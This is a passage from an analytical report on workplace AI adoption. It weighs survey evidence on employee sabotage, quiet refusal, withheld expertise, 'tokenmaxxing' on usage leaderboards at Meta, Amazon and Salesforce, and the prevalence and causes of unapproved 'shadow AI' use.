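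An employee who thinks AI reduces her value to the firm also fears replacement in a broad sense, so 9% may be too low. Because people could choose both reasons, the combined share depends on how many did. In 2025, if everyone who feared for their job also chose diminished value, the two reasons together cover 33% of saboteurs, or 10% of employees. If nobody chose both, they cover 61% of saboteurs, or 19% of employees. The same calculation for 2026 gives between 9% and 16%. Even these ranges slightly overstate the role of fear, since a copywriter who feels that AI makes her work less creative may be sure of keeping her job.

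Fear for their jobs was the most common reason saboteurs gave in 2026, but only 30% chose it. Angelo's headline in Fortune nonetheless gives fear as the explanation for sabotage by Gen Z. Lichtenberg later wrote that the 30% had cited it as their "primary motivation", but the published shares add up to more than 100%, so for some of them it may have been one reason among several.

The 2025 report doesn't break down employees' reasons by behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the 9% who feared for their jobs were among the one in ten who tampered, produced poor work or refused. The two groups could be largely the same people, which would be good evidence that fear drives resistance. But an employee who feared for her job might instead have refused training, or used an unapproved chatbot to keep up with her colleagues.

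Gallup's figures suggest that many employees who fear losing their jobs to AI don't report working against their employer's plans in any of these ways. According to Hoodline, 18% of US employees thought automation or AI could eliminate their job within five years, and the figure was 23% where the employer had adopted AI tools. The comparison with Writer's 9% is rough because the populations differ.

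### Layoff plans for people who don't use AI

In the same 2026 Writer survey, 60% of executives said they planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI, and 77% said that those who refuse to become proficient wouldn't be considered for promotion or leadership roles. Writer reported in its press release that 69% of executives said their company "is doing" layoffs due to AI, but wrote in its summary of the survey that 69% of companies are "planning" them.

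The press release's headline reports the 60% of executives as 60% of companies, but a single executive's plan may never become company policy. Employees seem to take the threat less seriously. EMARKETER reports that only 27% thought they could be fired for refusing to use AI. They may not know what their own bosses intend, they may work for different firms from the executives surveyed, or they may have noticed that executives act less harshly than they tell pollsters they will.

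Employees who do believe the threat face two risks. The analyst already had a reason to hide how much of her work AI can do, and now she could also lose her job for avoiding it. She could protect herself from both by pretending to use the approved tool while working by hand, at least until somebody checked.

### Pretending, avoiding and hesitating

In June 2026, Software Finder, a company that helps businesses compare software, surveyed 1,005 employed US workers, and 13% said they had pretended to use AI while doing a task manually. Macao News' *A sixth of US workers pretend to use AI* reports a similar share from a survey of 1,047 full-time professionals by the hiring platform Howdy. Software Finder didn't restrict its sample to AI users, so it could include people who refuse to use AI at all, whom Writer's survey left out.

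Its headline figure is much larger but much less useful, because the half of workers counted as "resisting" AI tools included everyone who described themselves as wait-and-see or reluctant, as well as those who actively avoided new AI tools. Waiting to find out whether a tool works is hardly resistance. When a new AI tool arrived, the most common response was to try it alongside the old way of working (36%), while 15% avoided it unless they had to use it. Lichtenberg wrote that half of workers described themselves as "actively resisting", but the survey answers don't support that.

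The measured role of fear also depends on the question in Software Finder's survey. Among all workers, 45% said that fear of becoming replaceable had made them less willing to use AI, but this includes people who are somewhat worried and use AI anyway. When hesitant workers named their main barrier, only 18% chose concern about AI replacing their role, fewer than chose distrust of the tool's output (24%) or a preference for their existing way of working (19%). If the hesitant workers are the same people as the "resisting" half, that 18% is about 9% of all workers, close to the Writer result.

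Writer's sample may also understate resistance among ordinary staff, because managers made up half of the employees in its 2026 sample. In Software Finder's survey, 57% of workers without management duties were hesitant or resistant, compared with 36% of managers.

WalkMe's *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026), published in August, describes a different kind of pretence. The survey, which Propeller Insights ran for WalkMe in June, covered 2,037 US adults who used AI in their jobs. Of these, 33% said they had pretended to be more skilled with AI than they were, and 32.5% said they had passed off AI-generated work as their own. If only about half of US employees use AI more than once a year, as Gallup found, a third of AI users would be roughly one in six of all employees. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI*, describes the sample as working adults without mentioning that they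 all used AI.

Neither behaviour is sabotage, because employees who exaggerate their skill with AI are trying to look like keen users, and those who pass off AI work as their own are hiding that they use it. WalkMe's trend is also evidence against a growing revolt. The share who had pretended in a meeting to know about AI fell from 45.2% in 2025 to 28.3% in 2026, and the share who passed off AI work as their own fell from 48.7%.

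One of the most inflated figures in this area comes from another WalkMe survey, the one in which 34% of workers didn't know which tools their employer approved. WalkMe's *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026) reports that 54% of workers at large companies had done a task by hand instead of with an AI tool at least once in the previous 30 days, and that another 33% hadn't used AI at all. Fortune (2026) added these together and concluded that roughly eight in ten workers were "either avoiding or actively rejecting" AI. That count would include an employee who uses the company assistant every day but once decides to write a difficult email herself. The 33% presumably includes people whose employer never gave them a tool.

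Omni Calculator (2026) provides a better measure of covert resistance because it asked about refusal and secrecy. In its survey of 918 employed adults, 26% said they had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team. Their most common reason for limiting their use of AI was pride in their own work (39%), followed by distrust of AI's accuracy (33%), and fear was rarely the reason. However, this is a company survey based on self-reports, and it may count people who quietly refused AI only once in a year.

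Gartner's own surveys give different pictures of employees' attitudes to AI. *47% of Workers Resist AI, Billions in Investments Fail* (Blake, 2026) reports on a Gartner survey of 11,838 workers in 40 countries, in which 47% of workers who were expected to use AI resisted it, mainly for fear of losing their jobs. The sample is large, but Blake doesn't define resistance, and the Software Finder survey shows that a loose definition can easily cover half of the workforce. Less than a year earlier, Gartner (2025) had reported that 65% of employees were excited about using AI at work. Gartner also rejected the idea that employee resistance explained AI's disappointing returns. In a survey of 2,986 employees, 37% didn't use AI, even though they could, because their co-workers weren't using it.

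### A plausible range

The figures become easier to compare once each has its behaviour and its base attached.

| Behaviour | Share | Of whom | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with metrics, poor output on purpose, or refusing tools or training | About 10% | US office employees who use AI | Writer, 2025 |
| Pretending to use AI while working manually | 13% | US workers | Software Finder |
| Avoiding new AI tools unless required | 15% | US workers | Software Finder |
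| Avoiding or refusing AI without telling a manager or team | 26% | Employed adults | Omni Calculator |
| Waiting to see, reluctant or avoiding | 50% | US workers | Software Finder |
| Bypassing AI tools at least once in 30 days | 54% | Workers at large companies | WalkMe, April 2026 |

Only two of the four acts in the top row, tampering with metrics and deliberately producing poor output, are strictly sabotage. If all four were equally common and nobody did more than one, about 5% of employees would have done one of those two. If everyone who did any of the four did at least one of those two, the share would be 10%. It could reach 20% if Writer meant that one in ten employees did each act, though Workplace Insight also read the figure as a total for all four.

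Because of errors in self-reports, the true share could be higher or lower than the surveys suggest. Some saboteurs won't admit it even in an anonymous survey. But online samples usually include some people who tick boxes carelessly, and when a behaviour is rare, a few percent of careless answers can make up much of the total. A defensible range for deliberate sabotage is about 3% to 10% of office employees who already use AI, though the lower end involves a fair amount of guesswork. In a firm with 1,000 such employees, that would be 30 to 100 people, compared with the roughly 290 implied by the headline figure.

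A reasonable estimate is that about 15% to 25% of workers resist AI in the wider sense, avoiding the tools when they can or quietly refusing them. Estimates of around half are defensible only if they include people who are merely hesitant, many of whom will start using a tool once it proves useful.

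## Refusal, withheld expertise and inflated use in real workplaces

Unlike the surveys, cases from named workplaces can reveal what an employee did, what the employer's records showed at the time, and how anyone found out. But journalists write about companies where something unusual happened, so these cases are little help in judging how common a behaviour is.

Employees hid how much they could produce long before AI. The sociologist Donald Roy spent eleven months in 1944 and 1945 as a drill operator in an American machine shop, which he described in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). On well-paid piecework, the operators limited their earnings to about $1.25 an hour because they believed that turning in more would lead the time-study man to cut the rate. On badly paid jobs, they dawdled and took the guaranteed hourly wage. Management counted the pieces accurately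 but was badly wrong about how many the shop could make. Roy knew it could make more because he was holding back output himself and keeping notes.

Software gave employees new ways to resist. In *Algorithms in Practice*, Christin (2017) observed web journalists, whose managers gave them audience statistics, and court staff, who received computer-generated risk scores for defendants. Both groups limited the influence of this data by foot-dragging, gaming the numbers or criticising them openly. An organisation could therefore have the software installed and producing figures that had little effect on decisions.

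Pretended compliance can also backfire. *Make Way for the Algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) follows a sales organisation where data specialists introduced a model to predict what customers would buy. The salespeople thought their personal knowledge of customers was better, and only pretended to go along with the model. Their apparent cooperation supported the specialists' favourable account of it, and the company eventually adopted it in full. Objecting openly might have served the salespeople better.

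### Refusal and alleged sabotage at IgniteTech

In *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff* (Lichtenberg, 2025), Eric Vaughan, chief executive of the enterprise software company IgniteTech, says he replaced most of his workforce because it resisted AI. Early in 2023 Vaughan decided that generative AI threatened the company's existence. IgniteTech paid for tools and classes and reserved every Monday for AI projects, banning customer calls and budget work that day, at a cost of 20% of payroll. Some employees told him outright that they wouldn't take part, and he dismissed them. By the first quarter of 2024 the company had replaced nearly 80% of its staff, according to headcount figures that Fortune reviewed.

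Almost every specific example in this account is of open refusal. The technical staff resisted most and talked about what AI couldn't do, while sales and marketing staff were keener. Some of the technical staff's objections were probably correct, because the models of early 2023 were weak. The article also reports sabotage, but it describes no damaged system, rigged trial or misleading log. Lichtenberg takes his examples of sabotage from the Writer survey, which defines it very loosely. Writer's chief strategy officer told him that such behaviour comes from frustration with tools that don't work, not from fear of the technology.

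The turnover may have another cause. IgniteTech and the recruiting company Crossover both belong to ESW Capital Group, according to Crossover. Forrester's *What To Do Next About Your Customer Advocacy Platform* describes ESW as a private equity firm known for buying software companies, cutting their costs and moving work offshore. Vardi (2019) reported in *Software Sweatshop* that Crossover was already searching the world for contract workers and had no interest in full-time employees.

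IgniteTech's treatment of Khoros, a software company it bought in 2025, fits this pattern. In *IgniteTech acquired Khoros to rebuild it*, Vaughan wrote that IgniteTech had finished a "full operating reset" in four weeks. Some employees left with severance pay, others stayed on in transition roles, and Crossover began recruiting on the first day. Vaughan invited Khoros staff to apply for the new jobs and called this the model "we've used to rebuild more than 150 companies". Four weeks is hardly long enough to train people in AI and find out who refuses. IgniteTech's own staff got months of training in 2023, so resistance may well explain some of the dismissals there, but many of the 80% might have lost their jobs anyway.

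The employees' side comes mostly from anonymous reviews. In Glassdoor's *Steer Clear Like The Plague* (2025), a software engineer alleges that the company buys firms and lays off 90% to 95% of their staff, and that employees must install software that records every keystroke and mouse movement. Glassdoor's *Challenging Environment with Significant Drawbacks* (2024) is about low take-home pay, long hours and poor morale. Neither reviewer mentions the AI training or anyone undermining it. Unhappy people are more likely to write reviews like these, and the company's overall ratings are much better. In June 2026, Glassdoor's *IgniteTech reviews* gave it 4.1 out of 5, with 83% approving of Vaughan. But people who left in 2023 probably wrote few of the recent reviews, so the high score doesn't show what happened to them.

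IgniteTech is therefore a documented case of refusal, but the sabotage is only alleged. It is also weak evidence about fear, since none of the reported objections were about losing a job to AI.

In 2025 Vaughan advised other companies not to copy him. *This tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance* (Stoller, 2026) reports that by June 2026 he was telling a conference that he would start by replacing people if he could do it again. An employee elsewhere who reads this could reasonably conclude that refusing quietly is safer. An employer that dismisses everyone who openly refuses may still have employees who want to refuse, and they will be harder to identify.

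### Expertise held back from AI agents

Employees who can't risk refusing can still share less than they know. This matters more now that an AI agent can load written instructions for a specialised task, because a good set of instructions can hold much of what makes an experienced employee valuable. Anthropic introduced a format for such instructions, called Agent Skills, in late 2025, and The World of Chinese reports that Microsoft, OpenAI and more than 20 other AI labs later adopted it.

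In the spring of 2026, a Chinese open-source project called colleague.skill made many office workers wonder who would write these files and whom they would describe. It is advertised as a way to turn a co-worker's abilities into a skill that an agent can use. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at an AI research institute in Shanghai, built it in four hours, according to the version of a Caixin cover story republished by Global Neighbours. In five days, the project collected over 6,600 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

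It was popular partly as a joke. Jiang's *Colleague Skill* describes it as a meme among young workers worried about their jobs, and people also shared supposed skills of Steve Jobs and the Buddha. But some employers were doing something similar in earnest. Hou's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (2026) reports that staff at a gaming media company in Shandong found themselves asking questions of an AI model trained on the working habits and conversations of a colleague who had resigned.

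Within a week of colleague.skill going viral, somebody released a tool called anti-distillation.skill. "Distillation" here means turning a person's know-how into a form that software can reuse. Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) describes how the tool rewrites the documents an employee has to hand over, replacing the important insights with correct but useless statements, while the employee keeps the real version. Another tool, keep-a-hand.skill, helps workers decide which of their skills, such as critical judgement, would be hardest to replace. They can then hand over the standard procedures and keep those skills to themselves.

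Suppose the analyst's firm asks her to document how she prices a contract. In a washed version, she might tell the agent to consider the client's history and current market conditions, but leave out the three warning signs that make her add 15%. The firm's records would show that she delivered the file on time and covered every heading. Her manager might notice the omission only when the agent underpriced a job, and even then might blame the model.

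These tools fit the claim about fear more closely than the knowledge-hiding surveys do, because they concern knowledge withheld from an employer's AI system rather than a colleague. But they are much weaker evidence of how many people withhold it. The anti-distillation tool attracted over 4 million views, but a view may only mean that someone enjoyed the joke. Views and stars don't measure how many employees gave an employer a washed document.

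Workers who fear being replaced don't always withhold their expertise. Xu Kejia, a Stanford student who interned at a Chinese technology company, told Caixin that her job turned out to be teaching an AI model to write animation scripts with a more human feel. She thought the people who trained the model might be the first to become obsolete. She evidently trained it anyway, although an intern has less to protect than someone with twenty years of expertise and a mortgage.

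### Meta's recording programme

Washing a document protects an employee only if the employer relies on what she writes. In April 2026 Meta began collecting know-how more directly, by installing software on its US employees' computers. Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reports that the software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to help train agents that could do work tasks on their own. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* adds that the software took occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta called it the Model Capability Initiative and promised not to use the data in performance reviews.

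Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, openly wanted to train AI on his employees' expertise. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quotes a leaked recording of a company meeting in which he said that AI models learn by watching very smart people do things, and that Meta's staff were on average much more intelligent than the contractors it could hire instead. Meta was also preparing to lay off 10% of its workforce, and employees could easily connect the layoffs to the AI training, whether or not Meta did.

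*Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reports that at first nobody could opt out of the company's tracking software. In May, about a week before the layoffs, employees left flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on top of toilet paper dispensers, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The flyers asked colleagues whether they wanted to work at the "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and directed them to a petition, which more than 1,600 people signed. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta responded in June with some concessions, including fixes for the software's drain on laptop batteries and more control over when it recorded. Staff could now pause it for 30 minutes at a time.

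The petition had warned that the programme could expose personal data, and later in June it did. According to an internal security notice, 45,000 data tables had been open to other employees. They contained full AI prompts, private conversations and information about performance. One employee said they also contained tax and medical records, according to Quartz (2026). An employee's formal security complaint led Meta to pause the programme. Meta said it had no indication that staff had improperly accessed the data. In a statement quoted in Outlook Business' *Meta Suspends Internal AI Training Programme Amid Privacy Breach*, it said it would resume the programme only when confident in its data protection, and that it had already gathered enough data to assess the tool's long-term value.

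This was open resistance, and Meta knew about it from the start. The petitioners mainly objected to the loss of privacy, the security risks and the lack of consent, and many people would dislike software that photographs their screen even if their jobs were secure. It is therefore hard to say how much of the anger came from fear of replacement.

Recording also misses some of what a reluctant employee could withhold. If the analyst deletes a row from a spreadsheet, the software can record the click but not her reason, unless she types it somewhere. An employer that wants her judgement as well as her keystrokes still needs some cooperation from her.

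### Inflated use and the token leaderboards

When employees withhold expertise, their employer has too little information. Several large technology companies had the opposite problem in the first half of 2026, when some employees inflated their AI use because the companies had made high use look desirable. AI companies count text in tokens of about four characters each, and employees called using as many as possible "tokenmaxxing".

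| Company | Target or ranking | What some employees did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | An employee-built ranking of the top 250 token users | Ran agents for hours and produced throwaway work |
| Amazon | Over 80% of developers to use AI each week; rankings by token use | Gave agents pointless tasks |
| Microsoft | Dashboards of token use and the share of code written by AI | Asked AI about things already in the documentation; built prototypes to throw away |
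| Salesforce | An expected minimum spend on two coding tools | Had AI build things unrelated to their work |

These employees did run the models, unlike the 13% of workers in the Software Finder survey who pretended to use AI while working by hand. Their usage logs would therefore show real use, and a reviewer would find the problem only by checking what they had asked for or what happened to the output.

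Meta's ranking was called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models, and gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend". It covered more than 85,000 employees, who together used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average. The total includes useful work, although it is often treated as a measure of waste.

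The cost is uncertain. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, calculated that Meta's total usage would cost $900 million at Anthropic's public price of about $15 per million tokens, and suggested that after discounts Meta could have paid more than $100 million. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, used a price of $5 per million to estimate that the top user alone might have cost Meta over $1.4 million. At that price, the company-wide total would be about $300 million. These estimates differ by up to a factor of nine, and none of them separates wasteful use from useful work.

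Meta let its engineers read one another's prompts, and some told Gergely that anyone who looked at those of the highest-ranked users could tell the work was throwaway. One also said that some outages seemed to come from careless AI-generated code by developers more interested in volume than quality. Meta therefore had the evidence to correct its misleading ranking, but apparently left it to curious colleagues to make the comparison. However, Gergely spoke to only a few engineers at Meta, and people competing for a title may not judge each other's work fairly.

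The ranking disappeared two days after the technology publication The Information reported on it in April. Gergely wrote that Meta had abolished it after a backlash. Meta told Munis that the employee who built it had taken it down without being asked, while the notice on the page said it was removed because its data had leaked outside the company. The wider incentive remained, as Meta kept a separate official dashboard for engineers and its head of personnel had already said that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026.

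Amazon's case is a little clearer, because employees admitted what they had done. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* recounts a Financial Times finding that some were using MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating agents, to raise their token counts. Several told 404 Media that they had cheated to climb a ranking called KiroRank, according to *Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated*. One did so after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

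Amazon closed its KiroRank leaderboard on 29 May, officially announcing that the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use. But according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that the tool had created extra costs and asked them not to use AI for its own sake. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that KiroRank was still in beta and that only some employees had used it. It also said that it tracks tokens to understand cost and discourages using them to measure developers' productivity.

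Amazon's two measures could be gamed in different ways. A developer could meet the weekly target by asking one trivial question, which costs almost nothing but makes the adoption rate meaningless. Climbing the ranking by volume takes a lot of tokens, so it is expensive as well as misleading. Closing KiroRank addressed only the ranking problem.

At Salesforce, a program on employees' computers showed their spending on AI coding tools and the minimum expected of them, at one point $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. Employees could also look up a colleague's spending on a website. According to an engineer who spoke to Gergely, many developers used it to find the average and then spent slightly more, which pushes the average up. If everyone aimed for 5% above the previous month's average, spending would double in a little over 14 months with no increase in useful work. Roy's machinists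 also watched their reported numbers carefully, though they were trying to keep them down.

### Status or job security

Employees inflate their AI use for different reasons. An engineer who leaves agents running overnight to become a Token Legend probably wants recognition, and perhaps has some fun. A software engineer at Microsoft, fairly new at the company and worried about job security, told Gergely that they had no interest in topping the leaderboard and wanted to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI".

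The engineer asked AI questions that the documentation already answered, which took about ten times as long as looking up the answers. The engineer also had it build features that nobody intended to use, and gave it tasks that would have been quicker to do by hand, then watched it fail. Microsoft's dashboards would have recorded this as enthusiastic adoption, and the misuse became known only because the engineer told a journalist.

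This is good evidence that worry about losing a job can produce false records, though it comes from one anonymous person. The engineer was afraid that managers would see too little AI use, which is not quite the same as fearing that AI could do the job. Someone can easily have both fears at a company that says AI is taking over coding, but they call for different remedies. Dropping the usage target would remove this engineer's reason to waste tokens, but it would do little for someone who expects an agent to have her job next year.

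The freelancers in Almog's experiment, by contrast, relied on AI less when an evaluator could see it. An employer could not tell from their figures or the Microsoft engineer's how much AI help was worth having.

Roytburg (2026) reports in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* that Amazon said token use wouldn't count in performance reviews, but several employees told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching it anyway. The employee who cheated after a complaint about low AI use had a concrete reason to doubt the reassurance, and people who don't believe an employer's promise about how it will use a number will act as though the promise hadn't been made.

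An employer could look for these motives in its own data. People who want status should produce a few very high totals, while people who want to be left alone should cluster just above the minimum or the team average, as the Salesforce developers reportedly did. A cluster wouldn't prove fear, since someone might find it easier to meet a target than to argue about it, but it would be a good reason to ask what the target was achieving. High totals can also come from real work. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive, though he gave no evidence for the productivity claim.

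### Shopify's reviewed dashboard

In 2025 Shopify, which makes software for online shops, built what may have been the first token leaderboard, and seems to have avoided most of this trouble. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, told Gergely that the company celebrated its heaviest users if they were doing great work with AI. When someone had spent $1,000 in a month, he asked them why. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" because it didn't want people competing for the top place.

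Shopify also added what it calls circuit breakers, which can cut off an employee's access if their spending jumps within a day. The employee can restore access by confirming that the increase was deliberate. The breakers have caught runaway agents and revealed faults in Shopify's own systems. Thawar has found it more useful to look at each person's cost per token than at their total spending, because people with unusually expensive tokens turned out to be doing in-depth work that he could learn from.

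At Shopify, unlike at Meta, someone follows up the number with a conversation. An engineer who had spent $1,000 on discarded prototypes would have to explain them to the head of engineering, which makes waste embarrassing. Meta's prompts were also available, but the ranking rewarded people before anyone had looked at what they had prompted.

Other employers can draw only limited conclusions from this. The account comes from the executive who runs the system, and no Shopify employee confirms or disputes it. A review of the heaviest users wouldn't catch someone like the Microsoft engineer, who wanted to be unremarkable. To find modest padding, a manager would also have to sample ordinary users and ask about their work without making a low number risky for them. Shopify still displays token spending on employees' internal profiles, so they may feel pressure to show a respectable figure.

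An employer with both quiet refusal and usage targets can underestimate some employees' AI use and overestimate others'. The dashboard figure is too low for the analyst, who uses her own chatbot, and too high for an engineer who wastes tokens to look keen. If both worked for the same firm, the errors could partly cancel, and the total might look about right.

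## How common unapproved AI use is, and why people do it

Many employees use AI that their employer hasn't approved, as the analyst does with her own chatbot. Survey estimates range from about a fifth of workers to nearly nine in ten, largely because the companies behind the surveys asked about different things.

### Why the estimates differ

One of the lower figures comes from *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025) by 1Password, which sells software for managing passwords and access. It found that 27% of employees had used AI applications their company hadn't bought or approved. Lenovo found that between a fifth and a third of employees at large organisations used AI outside the IT department's oversight, according to Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. Balakrishnan (2026) cites a Thomson Reuters survey of professionals that put the figure at just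 over a third.

The highest figure comes from Gartner, which found that 88% of employees with access to their employer's AI tools also used personal ones for work, according to Dynamic Business. *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*, in Human Resources Director, reports that 76% of 1,020 employees surveyed used AI tools they had found for themselves. But a personal tool isn't necessarily unapproved, because some employers let staff use their own accounts. In the second survey, 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones, so many of them had few alternatives to finding their own.

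The figures also depend on the period measured. Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and 51% did so every week. A newspaper could report either figure as the share of workers who use shadow AI. Ricoh's survey found that half of workers used unapproved tools every month, according to Hale's *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (2026).

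It also matters whether employees were breaking a rule. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures, reported in June 2026 that 66% of office professionals had used AI at work although they believed company policy didn't allow it (*66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work*). Cybernews, a security news site, found that 59% of US employees used AI tools their employer hadn't formally approved. However, the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* adds that only 10% of respondents to that survey said their employer strictly prohibited this. Even if all of that 10% used unapproved tools, at least 49% of respondents, or about five in six users, did so without knowing of a strict ban.

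PagerDuty's figure is hard to reconcile with that. Its respondents worked for companies with at least $500 million in revenue, and 86% said their employer had an AI policy, so they had more rules that they could break. Some may also have counted any tool not on an approved list as forbidden.

The best-documented figures come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which helped to fund the research. The study surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, and the results on misuse cover only employees who use AI. In the table, quotation marks show the exact wording of a question.

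| Kind of measure | Sponsor | Date and sample | Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever used | 1Password | 2025; 5,200 knowledge workers in six countries, over a third of them in IT or security | Had used AI applications the company hadn't bought or approved | 27% |
| Ever used | Microsoft | UK employees | Had used unapproved consumer AI at work | 71% (51% weekly) |
| Current use | Cybernews | August 2025; 1,003 employed US adults | Use AI tools the employer hasn't approved | 59% |
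| Monthly use | Ricoh | Reported October 2026; workers | Use unapproved tools every month | 50% |
| Personal tools | Gartner | Early 2026; 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries | Have the employer's AI tools but also use personal ones for work | 88% |
| Against the rules | PagerDuty | June 2026; 1,250 office staff outside IT | Had used AI they believed company policy didn't allow | 66% |
| Against the rules | Melbourne and KPMG | Published 2025; employees who use AI | "Used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines" | 44% |
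| Without IT oversight | Lenovo | December 2025 and January 2026; 6,000 employees in 12 countries | Use AI outside the IT department's oversight | 20% to 33% |
| Concealment | Melbourne and KPMG | Published 2025; employees who use AI | "Avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work" | 61% |

The 44% who broke a policy include 13% who said they did so rarely, which leaves 31% who did so at least sometimes. Since 27% of employees never use AI at work, the shares of all employees are lower:

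broke a policy at least once: 0.44 × 73% = 32%

broke a policy at least sometimes: 0.31 × 73% = 23%

An employee could also break an AI policy without using an unapproved tool, for example by putting customer records into the company's own assistant.

Based on these figures, more than half of office workers have probably used unapproved AI at least once, and between a third and a half probably use it in an ordinary month. Perhaps a quarter of employees knowingly break a rule more than rarely, though that estimate depends on a single study with 2024 data, and AI use has grown since. 1Password's 27% looks low for a measure of whether people had ever used unapproved AI. 1Password warns that employees often forget browser-based services when estimating their use of unapproved apps, and most people open chatbots in a browser.

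### How much people leave out

All these figures depend on employees admitting what they do. *Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2024) tested such admissions by asking 338 students at the University of Chicago about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI, but they put the figure for their peers at about 90%. The two answers should agree on average, as the University of Chicago explains, because everyone in the sample is also somebody's peer. When the researchers asked a second group of students about the gap, many mentioned shame and fear of looking incompetent.

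Asking about peers is a simple form of indirect questioning that lets people reveal something embarrassing without admitting to it, but it works only if they know what their peers do. The Hechinger Report points out that students routinely overestimate how much others drink or take drugs, and that AI is very visible on campus. It also describes the 90% as the share who believed that the average student uses AI. If students understood the question that way, the gap needn't involve any dishonesty, because all 338 could truthfully say that the typical student uses AI even if only 60% of students on campus did.

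A list experiment avoids guesses about other people. Researchers give one random group three harmless statements and ask only how many are true. A second group gets the same three plus the sensitive one. Nobody reveals which statements apply to them, but the difference between the averages gives an estimate for the sensitive behaviour:

estimated share = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

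If the averages were 1.60 and 1.46, for example, the estimate would be 14%.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with paid study participants on the research platform Prolific (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*). Of those asked directly, 11% said they had used AI to help complete a study. The list experiment gave an estimate of 14%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. On its own, this result suggests that embarrassment causes very little underreporting.

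The researchers also had a record of what people did, which workplace surveys lack. A separate group of 408 weekly ChatGPT users had donated their chat histories, and 68% of them had used ChatGPT for at least one study. About 63% of the people in the survey said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If those weekly users behaved like the donors, then at least 0.63 × 68%, or 43%, of everyone surveyed had used AI on a study. That is about three times what the list experiment found and nearly four times what people admitted when asked directly.

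This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The donors completed an average of about 1,750 submissions each, which gave them many chances to use ChatGPT at least once. They used it on only 1% of submissions, so an honest person could easily forget, or not think of one quick question as using AI. A list experiment protects people's privacy but doesn't help them remember. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that the format can also confuse people or make the subject seem more sensitive.

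So employees probably under-report unapproved use too, but adding 30 points to a workplace survey's result would not reliably correct for it, because students and paid research participants have different things to lose. Gillespie and colleagues expect some under-reporting in their own anonymous survey. But 56% of the AI users in it had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed, so some employees will describe approved use as unapproved and others will do the reverse. Asking senior people instead would hardly help. McKinsey's *Leaders underestimate employees' AI use* reports that executives thought 4% of employees used generative AI for at least 30% of their daily work, while 13% of employees said they did.

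The donated histories also show that counting users can be misleading. Of the donors, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the submissions it had helped with. If offices are similar, a firm where half the staff have used an unapproved chatbot may have a few people who use it constantly and many who tried it once.

### Slow provision, poor fit and easy access

Employees have bought their own software for decades, and Canale and Soulis summarise the usual explanations from research on shadow IT. Departments need tools sooner than the IT department can supply them, cloud services and consumer apps are easy to get, and the people who adopt them are rarely malicious. A related explanation is that the official software doesn't suit the work.

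Slow provision of AI tools and training clearly matters. In Lenovo's survey, 22% of AI users said their employer provided no AI tools for work, and 31% said it provided no training. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* presents these gaps as the cause of unapproved use. That is plausible, but the published figures don't show that the people without tools or training were the same people who worked outside IT's oversight. Gartner's 88% also counts against this explanation, because everyone in that group already had an AI tool from their employer.

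AI training is, if anything, associated with more misuse. In the Melbourne study, 63% of employees with AI training reported complacent or inappropriate use, compared with 46% of those without. This category includes both breaking policy and relying on AI output without checking it. Trained employees were still more likely to report such use after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. This doesn't mean that training causes misuse, since enthusiasts may seek out training. But a course probably won't end unapproved use.

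There is better evidence that employees use unapproved AI because approved tools don't meet their needs. About half of the employees in the Cybernews survey had approved AI tools, but only a third said these fully met their needs. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports that 44% of respondents in PagerDuty's survey had used AI to get around limits in approved workplace software. The MIT report described by Fortune found that official AI systems often had inflexible interfaces and didn't remember earlier work, while employees could adapt consumer tools to their own needs.

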